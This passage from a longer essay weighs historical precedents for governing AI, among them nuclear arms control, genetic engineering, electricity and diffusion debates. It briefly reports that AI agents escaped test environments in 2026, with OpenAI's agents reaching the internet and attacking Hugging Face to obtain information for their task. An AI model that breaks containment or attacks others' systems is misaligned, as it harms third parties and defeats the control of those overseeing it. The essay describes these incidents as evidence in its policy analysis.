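For AI that resembles nuclear technology, Vermeer considers an international agency that would share the benefits and watch for danger. For low-risk AI, governments could pay for research and leave most standards to engineers, as they did with the internet. He treats encryption as a warning because the U.S. government tried to restrict knowledge and software, and set national security against the interests of American companies.

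Genetic engineering provides one success and one failure. In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Some feared creating a microbe that caused cancer, so leading researchers called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments, and laboratories around the world complied. In 1975 about 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the work could resume under restrictions. American research guidelines soon included their recommendations.

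By 2013 a more precise tool, CRISPR-Cas9, had made it practical to alter human embryos in ways their descendants would inherit. Scientists again called for a halt. In 2018 a Chinese researcher announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. Other scientists had known of his plans and not stopped him. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Vermeer attributes the earlier success to a small community with a narrow technical question. The later debate involved ethics, larger commercial interests and many more people.

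His judgement that genetic engineering is not dual use depends on treating biological weapons as a separate subject. The Soviet Union was building a secret biological weapons programme at the time of Asilomar, and used genetic engineering in it. The halt worked as a laboratory safety measure, but it is much weaker evidence about restraint between rival states.

Several of Vermeer's assumptions about AI are also out of date. He wrote that peaceful, commercial uses dominated the discussion, and that public bodies in the United States did not yet lead AI governance. Companies still pay for most development, but military use is now the subject of major lawsuits, and several states have passed binding laws. He also found that scenarios of AI catastrophe were less detailed than those for nuclear war. Governments now have specific dangers to discuss, because models broke into real systems in 2026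 and AI helped to find weaknesses in encryption, although neither came close to threatening human survival.

A more basic problem is that his scheme works only if policymakers can separate one kind of AI from another. A single frontier model can now write office emails and find serious flaws in software. Training it takes expensive equipment, as nuclear technology does, but once someone steals or publishes the finished model, other people can copy it like an encryption program. Rules for training may therefore do little to control the copies.

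### Collingridge's dilemma and technological momentum

The British scholar David Collingridge described a problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Vermeer applies this to the internet's domain name system. A different early design might have made censorship harder, but the designers had little reason to think about censorship.

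Nuclear energy is evidence against the idea that early ignorance is the main obstacle to controlling a technology. Scientists foresaw an arms race before anyone had tested a bomb, but governments failed to prevent one because they did not trust each other. RWTH Aachen's *Can Nuclear History Serve as a Laboratory* points out that the future of nuclear energy looked as uncertain to the founders of the nuclear order as AI's future does today. This comparison is more accurate for nuclear power than for nuclear weapons.

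Chemistry counts against Collingridge's warning that control comes too late once an industry has grown. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect 84 years after the first ammonia plant opened, when chemical companies supplied much of the world economy. It was practical because it left their ordinary business alone. Collingridge's warning applies better to attempts to redesign a technology than to bans on one use of it. In aviation, interwar planners were confident in forecasts of bombing that proved badly wrong, a problem he did not emphasise.

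Thomas Hughes, an American historian of electric power, proposed a related idea, technological momentum. People can shape a young technology fairly easily, but a mature one has factories, trained staff and organisations with an interest in continuing, and it increasingly shapes the society around it. Hughes developed the idea in a 1969 study of BASF. After the First World War the company had engineers and equipment for high-pressure chemistry, so it moved from ammonia to methanol and then to petrol made from coal. The petrol was too expensive to sell without state support, which helped draw IG Farben, which BASF had merged into, towards the Nazi government.

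Momentum also fits the American mill owners who kept their steam-era shafts after buying electric motors. American nuclear power is the clearest case against it. By the early 1970s the industry had large manufacturers, experienced utilities and strong federal support, yet its expansion had stopped by the end of the decade. Hughes accepted that outside pressure could break a technology's momentum, but this makes the idea better at explaining why a technology lasted than at predicting whether one will. Frontier AI has similar commitments behind it, including Anthropic's promises to buy computing power, but such commitments can be cancelled. American utilities cancelled more than a hundred of the reactors they had ordered.

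## Nuclear weapons as a precedent for AI

People who argue about how to govern AI cite nuclear weapons more often than any other precedent. In a September 2026 article for the security website War on the Rocks, Gibbons notes that analysts have compared AI with at least fifty other things, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials, but thinks the nuclear comparison has become the dominant one. Some people conclude from it that their own country should build the most powerful AI first, while others conclude that an international agency should prevent such a race.

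### Who makes the comparison

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has called AI much more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, recommends *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* to his employees and has compared himself to the physicist Leo Szilard. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, often mentions the International Atomic Energy Agency when asked how governments could regulate AI. A September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs* gives these examples, and Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* summarises it in Romanian.

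Officials who want a national AI programme cite the Manhattan Project. In February 2025 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Supporters of international oversight cite international nuclear inspections. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) when an interviewer asked whether he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer. Horowitz and Kahn's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) opens with that exchange. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, has called for a treaty under which countries would inspect each other's AI, according to *The Nuclear Threat Is Roaring Back, Thanks to Donald Trump* (Rim Country Gazette, 2026).

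The nuclear freeze movement is a possible model for campaigners against superintelligence. The Federation of American Scientists, which Manhattan Project scientists founded in 1945, has held a workshop on what the nuclear age can teach about AI. Its report, FAS (2026), received funding from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development.

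Most of these proposals rest on an argument like this:

1. Advanced AI could give a country a large military advantage, and its misuse or failure could cause harm on a global scale.
2. Rival countries will therefore race to develop it, and no country can remove the danger by acting alone.
3. Nuclear weapons created the same problem, and governments kept it in check with deterrence, inspections and control of scarce materials.
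4. AI resembles nuclear technology closely enough for the same methods to work.
5. Governments should therefore adapt those methods to AI.

Most of the dispute is about how well governments managed nuclear weapons and whether AI is similar enough to them. Supporters of a new Manhattan Project for AI can avoid both questions because they only need to show that AI is powerful and that a rival might get it first.

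### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", an AI version of mutual assured destruction. In the nuclear version, neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. In the AI version, as summarised by Hatz (2025) in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a country that tried to dominate others with superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project by attacking its data centres and other infrastructure. If every government expected this, none would have much reason to try.

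A nuclear power can wait until after an attack to retaliate, because some of its missiles are hidden in submarines. But a country that relies on sabotage to deter a rival's AI project has to act before the project succeeds, so it must know how far the rival has got. It could attack a harmless project by mistake or miss a dangerous one.

Preventive attacks are therefore a closer precedent than mutual assured destruction. The Foreign Affairs essay says Israeli air strikes destroyed the nuclear programmes of Iraq and Syria, which overstates the result in Iraq. Israel bombed a reactor there in 1981, but inspectors uncovered a large secret weapons programme ten years later. Some historians think the attack led Iraq to put more effort into getting a bomb.

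Cold War strategists also used game theory to study rivalry, and Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, applies two of their games to AI. Suppose that two rivals can each either slow down or race. For each of them there are four possible results:

- T: it races while the other slows down
- R: both slow down
- P: both race
- S: it slows down while the other races

The games differ only in which result is worst:

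Prisoner's Dilemma: T > R > P > S

Chicken: T > R > S > P

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though they would prefer that both slow down. In Chicken, if both sides race, the result is a catastrophe, so each tries to frighten the other into giving way. The strategist Thomas Schelling imagined two enemies with matches in a room full of petrol. Neither can credibly threaten to start a fire that would kill them both, but either can make an accident more likely.

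Kluth notes that rivals who play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly can reach a stable arrangement. Suppose each side slows down until the other cheats, then races from then on. Slowing down is worthwhile if

chance of another round ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)

Suppose each side gets 5 if it cheats while the other cooperates (T), 3 if both cooperate (R) and 1 if both cheat (P). Cooperation can then last only if each side believes there is at least a 50 per cent chance of another round. American and Soviet leaders could usually expect their rivalry to continue. A government that thinks the next AI model might settle the contest has much less reason to hold back. The formula also assumes that each side can see when the other cheats.

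Kluth believes that AI is changing too fast for this kind of stability and is closer to the game of Chicken. Hatz describes another model, by Stafford and colleagues, that combines an arms race with a patent race. In that model, spending on safety can increase the danger by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner.

### Chips as fissile material

Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without uranium or plutonium, so inspectors track them. Several proposals for AI treat advanced chips the same way, because chips are physical and few companies can make the best ones. The supply depends on Nvidia, TSMC and the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines TSMC uses to produce its most advanced chips.

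Hatz describes "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe named after Atoms for Peace. Participating countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict chip supplies to countries that did not join. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed an agreement that would let only countries with adequate domestic regulation own the most powerful chips, according to Digi24.

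Supporters of chip controls acknowledge that chips are not a perfect equivalent of nuclear material. In work that Hatz reviews, Sastry and colleagues point out that chips give off no radiation, which makes hidden ones harder to find. Once a trained model has leaked, people can keep using and copying it even if they could never have trained it, and nuclear technology has nothing similar. Physics also makes nuclear rules easier to keep up to date, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has changed little since 1945, while the computing needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling.

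Chip controls also have a political problem. Countries without nuclear weapons have long complained that the Non-Proliferation Treaty divides the world into haves and have-nots, and a club of chip owners would create the same division. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. They doubt that governments will reach a similar agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean.

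### An "IAEA for AI"

An international agency for AI could set safety standards, conduct research, inspect data centres and help countries use the technology safely. Critics doubt that inspectors could keep up with software that changes quickly and spreads easily, and point out that the IAEA has struggled to enforce its own rules. Hatz finds that many scholars would rather combine ideas from several organisations, such as the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the European physics laboratory CERN.

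The IAEA was weak at first, so an AI agency could also start small and gain powers later. The difficulty is that this takes time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not take effect until 25 years after Hiroshima.

Hatz also cites a 2023 study by Mauricio Baker, who concluded that checking compliance with an AI treaty might be no harder than with some nuclear agreements if governments focused on chips and prepared the methods early. By contrast, Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) describes traditional arms control as a poor fit for artificial general intelligence and proposes alternatives, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

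### Hatz's review of 43 works

Hatz reviewed what scholars learn from comparing AI to nuclear weapons. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then followed up their references. She included works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions. She left out works that barely discussed a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing law to AI weapons. The remaining 43 works addressed four problems.

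| Problem | What scholars study | Example of a lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development | Physicists' secrecy, the Manhattan Project, the Baruch Plan | Do not count on secrecy to leave time for safety work |
| International security | Deterrence, arms races, Atoms for Peace | Closely matched rivals may be especially dangerous |
| International institutions | The IAEA and arms control treaties | Check physical things such as chips where possible |
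| Domestic safety | Licensing, liability and accident reports in nuclear power | Make developers show that risks are below a set limit |

Her main conclusion is that AI and nuclear technology do not have to be very similar for the comparison to be useful. It can supply concepts, such as deterrence, and examples of failed policies to avoid. It can also make bold options respectable, since the United States once seriously proposed international ownership of the atomic industry.

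Hatz is right that a comparison can be useful without providing a template, but it can serve as a warning only if the two cases are similar in some way. The failure of the Baruch Plan is relevant to AI only if governments today would also reject a deal that preserved a rival's lead. They probably would, because this depends on how states behave rather than on how the technology works. Bold precedents are not always good ones, as the 1940s proposals to attack the Soviet Union show.

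The way Hatz chose the works also limits her conclusion. She required each one to engage with nuclear history and make recommendations, which favoured scholars who already found the comparison useful. Her review shows how they use it, but not whether it leads to better policy.

### The range of uses

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept that nuclear technology and AI both depend on limited physical inputs. But they argue that nuclear rules relied on a firm line between peaceful and military uses, and that AI has no such line. Horowitz and Kahn add that a country gains power gradually as it acquires more AI, whereas it either has a nuclear weapon or does not.

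Civilian and military nuclear technology overlap, since the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel and bomb material. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, about two dozen countries also keep some ability to build nuclear weapons without having any. Supporters of AI controls can therefore reply that governments do not need to regulate every use of AI, just as safeguards do not cover every use of electricity from a reactor.

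This is a good defence of rules for the largest training projects or for particular weapons, but it does not solve the problem of a single model with both harmless and dangerous uses. Inspectors can measure uranium enrichment as a percentage, but nobody has an equally reliable measure of how dangerous a model is.

### Private builders

Governments commissioned nuclear weapons and still control them, while companies build AI for profit. Gibbons compares the American president, who alone can order a nuclear attack, with the head of an AI company, who can decide alone to release a model that might eventually help people cause great harm. The president's sole authority worries many voters and members of Congress, but voters elect the president and Congress can impeach him, whereas executives answer to investors.

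AI companies are better compared with the owners of nuclear power stations than with armies. Private companies run most American reactors, but they need a licence and must report safety problems. A 1957 law also requires them to carry insurance and limits their liability for an accident. Several works in Hatz's review use nuclear liability law or safety regulation as a model for AI. This approach does not depend on a treaty with China, and LaRoche and Panda consider domestic governance the harder and more urgent task in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026).

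Regulators would still need to know what counts as safe. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a pump will fail, but AI developers have no comparable understanding of their models.

### Copying and public release

Knowledge of how to build the bomb spread quickly, yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons, because making them also takes rare material and expensive factories. Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no ingredient that governments can withhold in the same way, and that computing power is only the closest equivalent.

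Supporters of chip controls can answer that running many copies of a large model also takes many chips. Limiting the supply of chips would slow a government that wanted to use a stolen model throughout its economy or armed forces. It would do less to stop a small criminal group, which might need only a few copies. That AI models can be copied is a serious objection to any plan that treats them like warheads, but chip controls could still delay rivals.

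Unlike nuclear weapons, AI is also released to the public. The American military uses the word "surety" for measures that keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under its control. Gibbons contrasts this with the approach of AI companies, which earn money by giving as many people as possible access to their models. She also describes a July 2026 test in which OpenAI's agents escaped onto the internet and attacked the AI company Hugging Face to get information for their assigned task.

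Companies can still withhold a model or release it slowly. Anthropic initially limited one of its Mythos models to trusted organisations so they could fix weaknesses in their software, and OpenAI delayed the release of its most advanced model. Gibbons suggests isolating models more strictly during tests and possibly delaying their public release. She argues that if models are as dangerous as some experts claim, they deserve the same protection as nuclear weapons, though she doubts this is possible.

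### The missing Hiroshima

Governments discussed international control of nuclear energy after everyone had seen what an atomic bomb could do. According to the Foreign Affairs essay, AI has had no comparable event. Models have broken out of tests, but these incidents caused no widespread damage and are remote from most people's lives, so they are unlikely to create lasting pressure for oversight.

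Hiroshima did not lead to international control either. The Baruch Plan failed, and more limited agreements came only years later. A disaster can make governments willing to consider controls, but they still need a plan their rivals can accept.

Some dangers from AI may also build up too slowly to provide a single shock. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* argues that AI risks are more like nuclear winter, the long cooling that could follow a nuclear war, than like the explosions. It warns that comparing AI with a sudden attack could encourage the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. A government that expects one decisive breakthrough may decide that it must get there first, whatever the risks.

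### Success or luck

Even if AI closely resembled nuclear weapons, the precedent would help only if governments had managed those weapons well. The Foreign Affairs essay argues that people give nuclear institutions too much credit. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes mainly because of American pressure. The cost deterred Sweden and Switzerland, and Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted nuclear weapons enough to acquire them anyway.

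The world was also lucky to avoid a nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. An American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the American fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear weapons. American officers planned an invasion of Cuba without knowing how many Soviet nuclear weapons were there.

A simple calculation shows how little the absence of war proves. If the risk of nuclear war is the same every year,

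chance of 81 peaceful years = (1 − yearly risk)^81

If the yearly risk of a nuclear attack were 0.1 per cent, the chance of getting from 1945 to 2026 without another one would be 92 per cent. If the risk were 1 per cent, the chance would still be 44 per cent. The historical record is therefore consistent with both a fairly safe system and one that would probably fail within a century.

Luck and good policy may both help explain the absence of nuclear war. After the Cuban crisis the superpowers set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow, which reduced the danger of misunderstanding, though nobody can measure by how much. The spread of nuclear weapons is better evidence about the effect of policy than the absence of war is, because governments made many separate decisions about whether to build them. But an agency for AI would not automatically have the alliances and superpower pressure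 that backed up nuclear safeguards.

In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, McNamara points out that several nuclear treaties have collapsed just as people have begun to cite them as models for AI. The 1987 agreement on medium-range missiles ended in 2019, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026. McNamara still thinks a broad look at arms control can produce useful parallels, along with irrelevant ones.

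### Ferguson's case for détente

The historian Niall Ferguson argued in 2026 that the Cold War superpowers eventually had theories of how to use and limit their weapons, and agreements based on those theories, while AI policy has neither. He wants the United States and China to move quickly to a similar détente, with arms control for AI. He also expects that less competition between governments would give the leading American companies less reason to behave ruthlessly.

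Ferguson's model has the advantage of not requiring friendship or a world authority. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict missile defences and froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers, while remaining rivals. Each side checked the other's compliance mainly by satellite. But both kept adding warheads to their missiles, and détente had broken down by the end of the decade.

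The 1972 agreements also came after each side had built enough weapons to survive an attack and strike back. The United States and China have no comparable balance in AI, and satellite images cannot show what AI models a data centre is training. Détente is therefore a more promising model for crisis communication and limited safety cooperation than for an early cap on AI capabilities. Even safety cooperation can be difficult. Hatz describes a study by Ding which found that sharing complex nuclear safety technology required a lot of trust because it could reveal sensitive information.

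Comparing AI to electricity, the main alternative precedent, suggests gradual adoption and puts less emphasis on catastrophe. Chakravorti (2026) prefers the nuclear comparison because the early nuclear years also combined brinkmanship, financial speculation and weak institutions. Governments may reasonably use both precedents. Electricity is more useful for understanding how AI could spread through factories and offices, and nuclear history for understanding rivals who fear each other gaining a sudden military advantage.

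### The Human Genome Project as another model

Compared with other large scientific programmes led by governments, the Manhattan Project had an unusually clear goal, one customer and a war to justify secrecy. It began partly from fear of a German bomb. By late 1944, Allied investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the work continued. Einstein later said his greatest regret was signing the letter that had warned Roosevelt about such a bomb.

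The Human Genome Project offers a different model. From 1990 to 2003, public laboratories in six countries worked together to sequence human DNA. The United States spent about $3 billion on the project and set aside 3 to 5 per cent of its programme's budget to study ethical, legal and social questions. In 1996 the main laboratories agreed to publish new sequences within 24 hours. Celera, a private company, began competing with the public laboratories in 1998 and probably made them work faster.

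An AI project similar to the Human Genome Project could pay for shared research on testing models and understanding how they work, without countries first having to agree on who could own powerful AI. The weakness of this approach is its openness, because publishing a frontier model could help anyone who wanted to break into computers, whereas publishing a human gene sequence gave armies little immediate help. The Human Genome Project is a good precedent for safety research whose results can be public, but it offers little guidance on restraining a military rival.

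### Which nuclear lessons still apply

The lessons about political behaviour transfer best to AI. Governments are unlikely to accept a plan that preserves a rival's lead, and detailed proposals are more useful if they exist before a crisis. Secrecy may delay a competitor, but Ord's history gives developers good reason not to count on a long head start. These lessons do not depend on AI resembling uranium, and neither does the case for direct communication between rivals, which is cheap and needs no inspectors.

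Domestic safety regulation is also a useful precedent for AI, but a major limitation is that regulators need better ways to evaluate models. Licensing, insurance and accident reports can work for private companies, and a government can introduce them without waiting for an international agreement.

Chip controls may slow rivals while the strongest models need large numbers of advanced chips, but they cannot be as lasting a barrier as the need for plutonium is for nuclear weapons. Deterrence helps describe how rivals might threaten each other, but sabotaging a rival's AI would require much better information about it than governments are likely to have.

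The IAEA's method of accounting for nuclear material would not work for AI models, because people can copy them perfectly. An AI agency could count chips or inspect large data centres, but it could not confirm that every copy of a dangerous model was accounted for. The small number of nuclear powers is weak evidence that governments could keep advanced AI in a few hands. Limiting the bomb to nine countries took scarce materials, strong alliances and repeated threats, and the most determined governments still obtained it.

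## Slow diffusion, and whether history is a guide at all

People who compare AI with electricity usually expect it to spread over decades, because American factories took that long to rebuild around electric motors. Their critics expect AI to spread much faster, because it can itself help people adopt it and help researchers improve it. People also disagree about whether to trust any of these precedents, since familiar stories may make people underestimate how new the situation is.

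### The case for slow diffusion

In April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the case for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if its abilities keep improving quickly. They use "normal" to mean that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, not that its effects will be small or predictable.

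Like Ding, *AI as Normal Technology* separates invention from diffusion, but it divides each into two stages. The examples below come from Narayanan's presentation in *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Some knowledge comes only from experiments in the real world |
| Products | An AI code editor | A capable model may still be unreliable where mistakes are costly |
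| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Users need time to learn |
| Adaptation | Highly personalised software | Organisations, laws and professions have to change together |

Safety concerns can slow the development of a product, as they did with self-driving cars. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving provided better data. But this took over two decades, because developers could not safely put large numbers of cars on the road while the software still drove badly.

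Adaptation can be slower still. American air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the cost of not replacing it is obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that AI often speeds up work that was not causing the delay. A simple formula shows why this matters:

time needed = (1 − share of work AI speeds up) + (share of work AI speeds up ÷ speed-up)

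If AI does 30 per cent of a job ten times faster, the job still takes 73 per cent of the original time (70 + 3). Even an infinitely fast AI would only reduce that to 70 per cent.

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that AI does most of its good and harm when people use it, not when developers build it, so governments have time to act and many places to do so. They therefore recommend resilience, which means spreading defences through society so that accidents and attacks do less damage. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they call attempts to limit who has advanced AI "brittle" because these rely on a single chokepoint. They argue that such limits still appeal to governments because intervening in a few companies is easier to justify than repairing the ordinary process of making policy.

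### The case that AI will speed its own adoption

The AI Futures Project, a research group, is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over its own development. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that they studied the most cautious users, when the boldest will determine how fast AI spreads.

Hospitals, for example, have used a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that missed two-thirds of cases in practice, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Buying such a tool takes meetings, contracts and training, but a doctor can ask ChatGPT for a second opinion without any of these. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12 per cent used AI to help with diagnosis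 in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The two surveys evidently asked about different things, so neither figure shows how far doctors rely on AI.

The critics also think adoption by most people matters less than adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products. If AI speeds up their research, they can build better AI, which speeds it up further. The critics expect this loop to produce systems that could overcome other obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape.

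Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a better-designed AI would still face external obstacles, such as laws and slow experiments. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

### Users, working hours and reorganised firms

The figures on adoption support both sides because they measure different things. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay cites a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) in August 2024, within two years of its mass-market launch. Personal computers had reached only 20 per cent in three years. But AI cost far less than a computer, and most people used it rarely, for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. The survey's estimate of the effect on productivity follows from

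productivity gain = share of working hours using AI × gain in those hours

With a 25 per cent gain in the hours that people spent using AI, the result is between 0.125 and 0.875 per cent.

A later round of the survey found heavier use. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis reported that by August 2025 about 55 per cent of adults used generative AI, spending 5.7 per cent of working hours on it and saving 1.6 per cent of working hours. A 2026 Foreign Affairs article, which Minval Politika republished in Russian, puts American use at about 30 per cent, five times higher than for smartphones, the internet or electricity at the same age. The lower figure presumably counts a narrower kind of use.

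Narayanan and Kapoor especially criticize a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. The chart compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until a person's friends join, and with Netflix, which required a subscription. They add that ChatGPT had apparently reached only 200 million users a year later. Growth later picked up, and OpenAI counted 800 million weekly users by October 2025.

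They also point out that, almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, less than 1 per cent of users chose them on any given day. That figure, from Sam Altman, was for free users; among subscribers it was 7 per cent. Within days of the release of GPT-5, which selected the right model automatically, the share rose to 7 per cent among free users and 24 per cent among subscribers. In this case, a change to the product quickly increased use that had seemed to be held back by slow-changing habits.

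Counting firms gives a lower figure than counting people. In the US Census Bureau's regular business survey, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 per cent in autumn 2023 to 9.7 per cent in August 2025. Even this overstates how many firms have reorganised around AI, because a firm that uses a chatbot to write advertisements counts the same as one that has redesigned its work. The old census of factory motors had a similar flaw.

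### Two estimates from one comparison

Electricity and AI are easier to compare by how much work people did with each than by how many people used them. American factories first used electric motors in 1883, and motors supplied 5 per cent of the capacity for driving machinery by 1899, 16 years later. AI reached 5.7 per cent of working hours two years and nine months after ChatGPT's release. On this rough measure AI spread almost six times faster:

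16 ÷ 2.75 ≈ 5.8

Factories then needed another 20 years before their productivity began to surge in 1919. If AI shortens this second stage by the same ratio, the stage would last about three and a half years from August 2025, and a surge would begin in early 2029. If firms take as long to reorganise as factories did, it would begin in 2045.

Neither date is a forecast, since machine capacity and working hours are different things and a single ratio is a weak basis for prediction. The calculation does show that the two sides disagree about how fast companies will reorganise. Early use has clearly spread faster than it did with electricity, but that does not establish the pace of reorganisation.

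So far the effect on productivity has been small. In December 2025 the IMF article described AI's contribution as modest, but said that, if computing is any guide, it should come sooner than it did with earlier general-purpose technologies. The economist Krugman writes in *After the Bubble Bursts* that the data do not yet clearly show large payoffs. The writer Sebastian Mallaby, interviewed in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* (2026), thinks that AI is improving very fast but that companies will need a long time to work out how to use it, except in programming, where it is already very useful.

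### Automated research and other tests

The critics' case depends most on what happens inside the AI companies. The AI Futures Project quotes Sam Altman as saying that perhaps nothing about advanced AI is as significant as its use to speed up AI research. It also cites Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, who said in 2025 that AI was already writing 30 per cent of the company's code.

Writing code is only part of research, so Nadella's figure does not show how much faster research became. The bottleneck formula implies that the work AI does badly could limit the overall gain. Narayanan and Kapoor add that although the number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, researchers crowd around popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. They expect AI to take over AI research gradually, with no single moment when it begins to improve itself. The critics also expect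 no sudden jump, but point out that continuous growth can still be extremely fast.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. The critics reply that human abilities evolved on the African savannah, where nobody needed to forecast as accurately as possible, so there is no reason to think people are close to the limit of what is possible.

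Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people's abilities come more from their tools than from their biology. Trained forecasters can use AI too, so better AI could improve their forecasts as well as its own. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that sheer computing power helps much less in forecasting than in chess.

Some of the events of 2026 are harder to fit into their account of slow diffusion, because the effects came before public release. Neither the break-ins during tests nor the discovery of weaknesses in encryption depended on millions of people using the technology or on firms reorganising around it. The switch to new encryption standards fits much better, since it will take years.

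### Waiting for harm before regulating

If diffusion is slow, governments may be able to wait and see what goes wrong. Brian Williamson, a technology policy consultant, recommends this in an opinion piece for CEPA, a Washington think tank. He argues that regulators dealt with particular dangers, such as unsafe railways, rather than trying to control steam or electricity in general. The railway rules remained useful when diesel and electric engines replaced steam. Similarly, if AI makes mass surveillance cheap, he thinks a country may need a surveillance law that covers both people and machines, rather than an AI law. Early rules could also delay benefits and leave people dependent on human decisions that may be worse than AI's.

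Steam is also an example of the harm that waiting can do. By one contemporary count, about 230 boiler explosions on American steamboats killed more than 2,500 people between 1816 and 1848. Congress passed a weak safety law in 1838 but did not create an effective inspection system until 1852. Society recovered, and engineers could learn from each explosion, but waiting is a much worse policy when the first serious accident could be very large or irreversible.

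Some early warnings about nuclear weapons were right. In June 1945, before any nuclear test, a committee of scientists led by the physicist James Franck told the American government that using the bomb without warning could start an arms race. They thought other countries might need only three or four years to overcome the American lead. The first Soviet test came just over four years later.

Other warnings remain unproven. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* cites an editorial that Freda Kirchwey, the magazine's editor, wrote days after the bombing of Hiroshima. She believed humanity would eventually destroy itself unless a powerful international body controlled the bomb. No such body exists, and no nuclear war has followed. The British forecasts of deaths from German bombing were wrong. An expert warning is therefore a reason to examine a danger early, but it doesn't prove that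 the danger is real.

Waiting also relies on a disaster to make governments act. In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, the historian Garton Ash (2026) doubts that even a catastrophe would bring countries together, and he considers the think tank Chatham House too optimistic for suggesting that a major crisis could. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) concludes that policymakers will have to decide while the evidence is still uncertain. Incident reporting and better testing are useful early steps because they cost little and could help regulators notice smaller harms before a large one.

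### How leaders choose precedents

Historians and political scientists have studied how governments use the past, mostly in decisions about war. In *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973), the historian Ernest May examined American foreign policy from the Second World War to Vietnam. He found that officials often relied on history but usually used it badly. They tended to seize on the first parallel that came to mind, without looking for others or asking how it might mislead them. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, President Truman thought of Manchuria, Ethiopia and Austria, where other countries had failed to stop aggression in the 1930s.

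In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong tested whether historical analogies affect leaders' decisions or only help to justify them. He used government documents and interviews to study why the United States sent large forces to Vietnam in 1965. He argued that analogies help leaders define a situation, judge what is at stake and find possible responses, and that they also help leaders judge whether each response would work, whether it would be right and how dangerous it would be.

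The Korean War was the most influential analogy in Khong's account. It suggested that American troops could save South Vietnam, but also that China might join the war if the United States attacked the North too heavily. This helps explain why President Lyndon Johnson chose gradual bombing and ground troops over harsher options, which a general wish to resist communism could also have justified.

George Ball, a senior State Department official, told his colleagues in 1964 that Vietnam was not Korea. South Korea had a stable government and had faced an open invasion, and the United States had fought there with the support of the United Nations. None of this was true of South Vietnam. Ball preferred to compare the war to France's defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, but his colleagues kept comparing it to Korea. Khong explained their choice with psychological research showing that people pick analogies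 by obvious resemblance, then interpret new evidence to fit them and seldom give them up.

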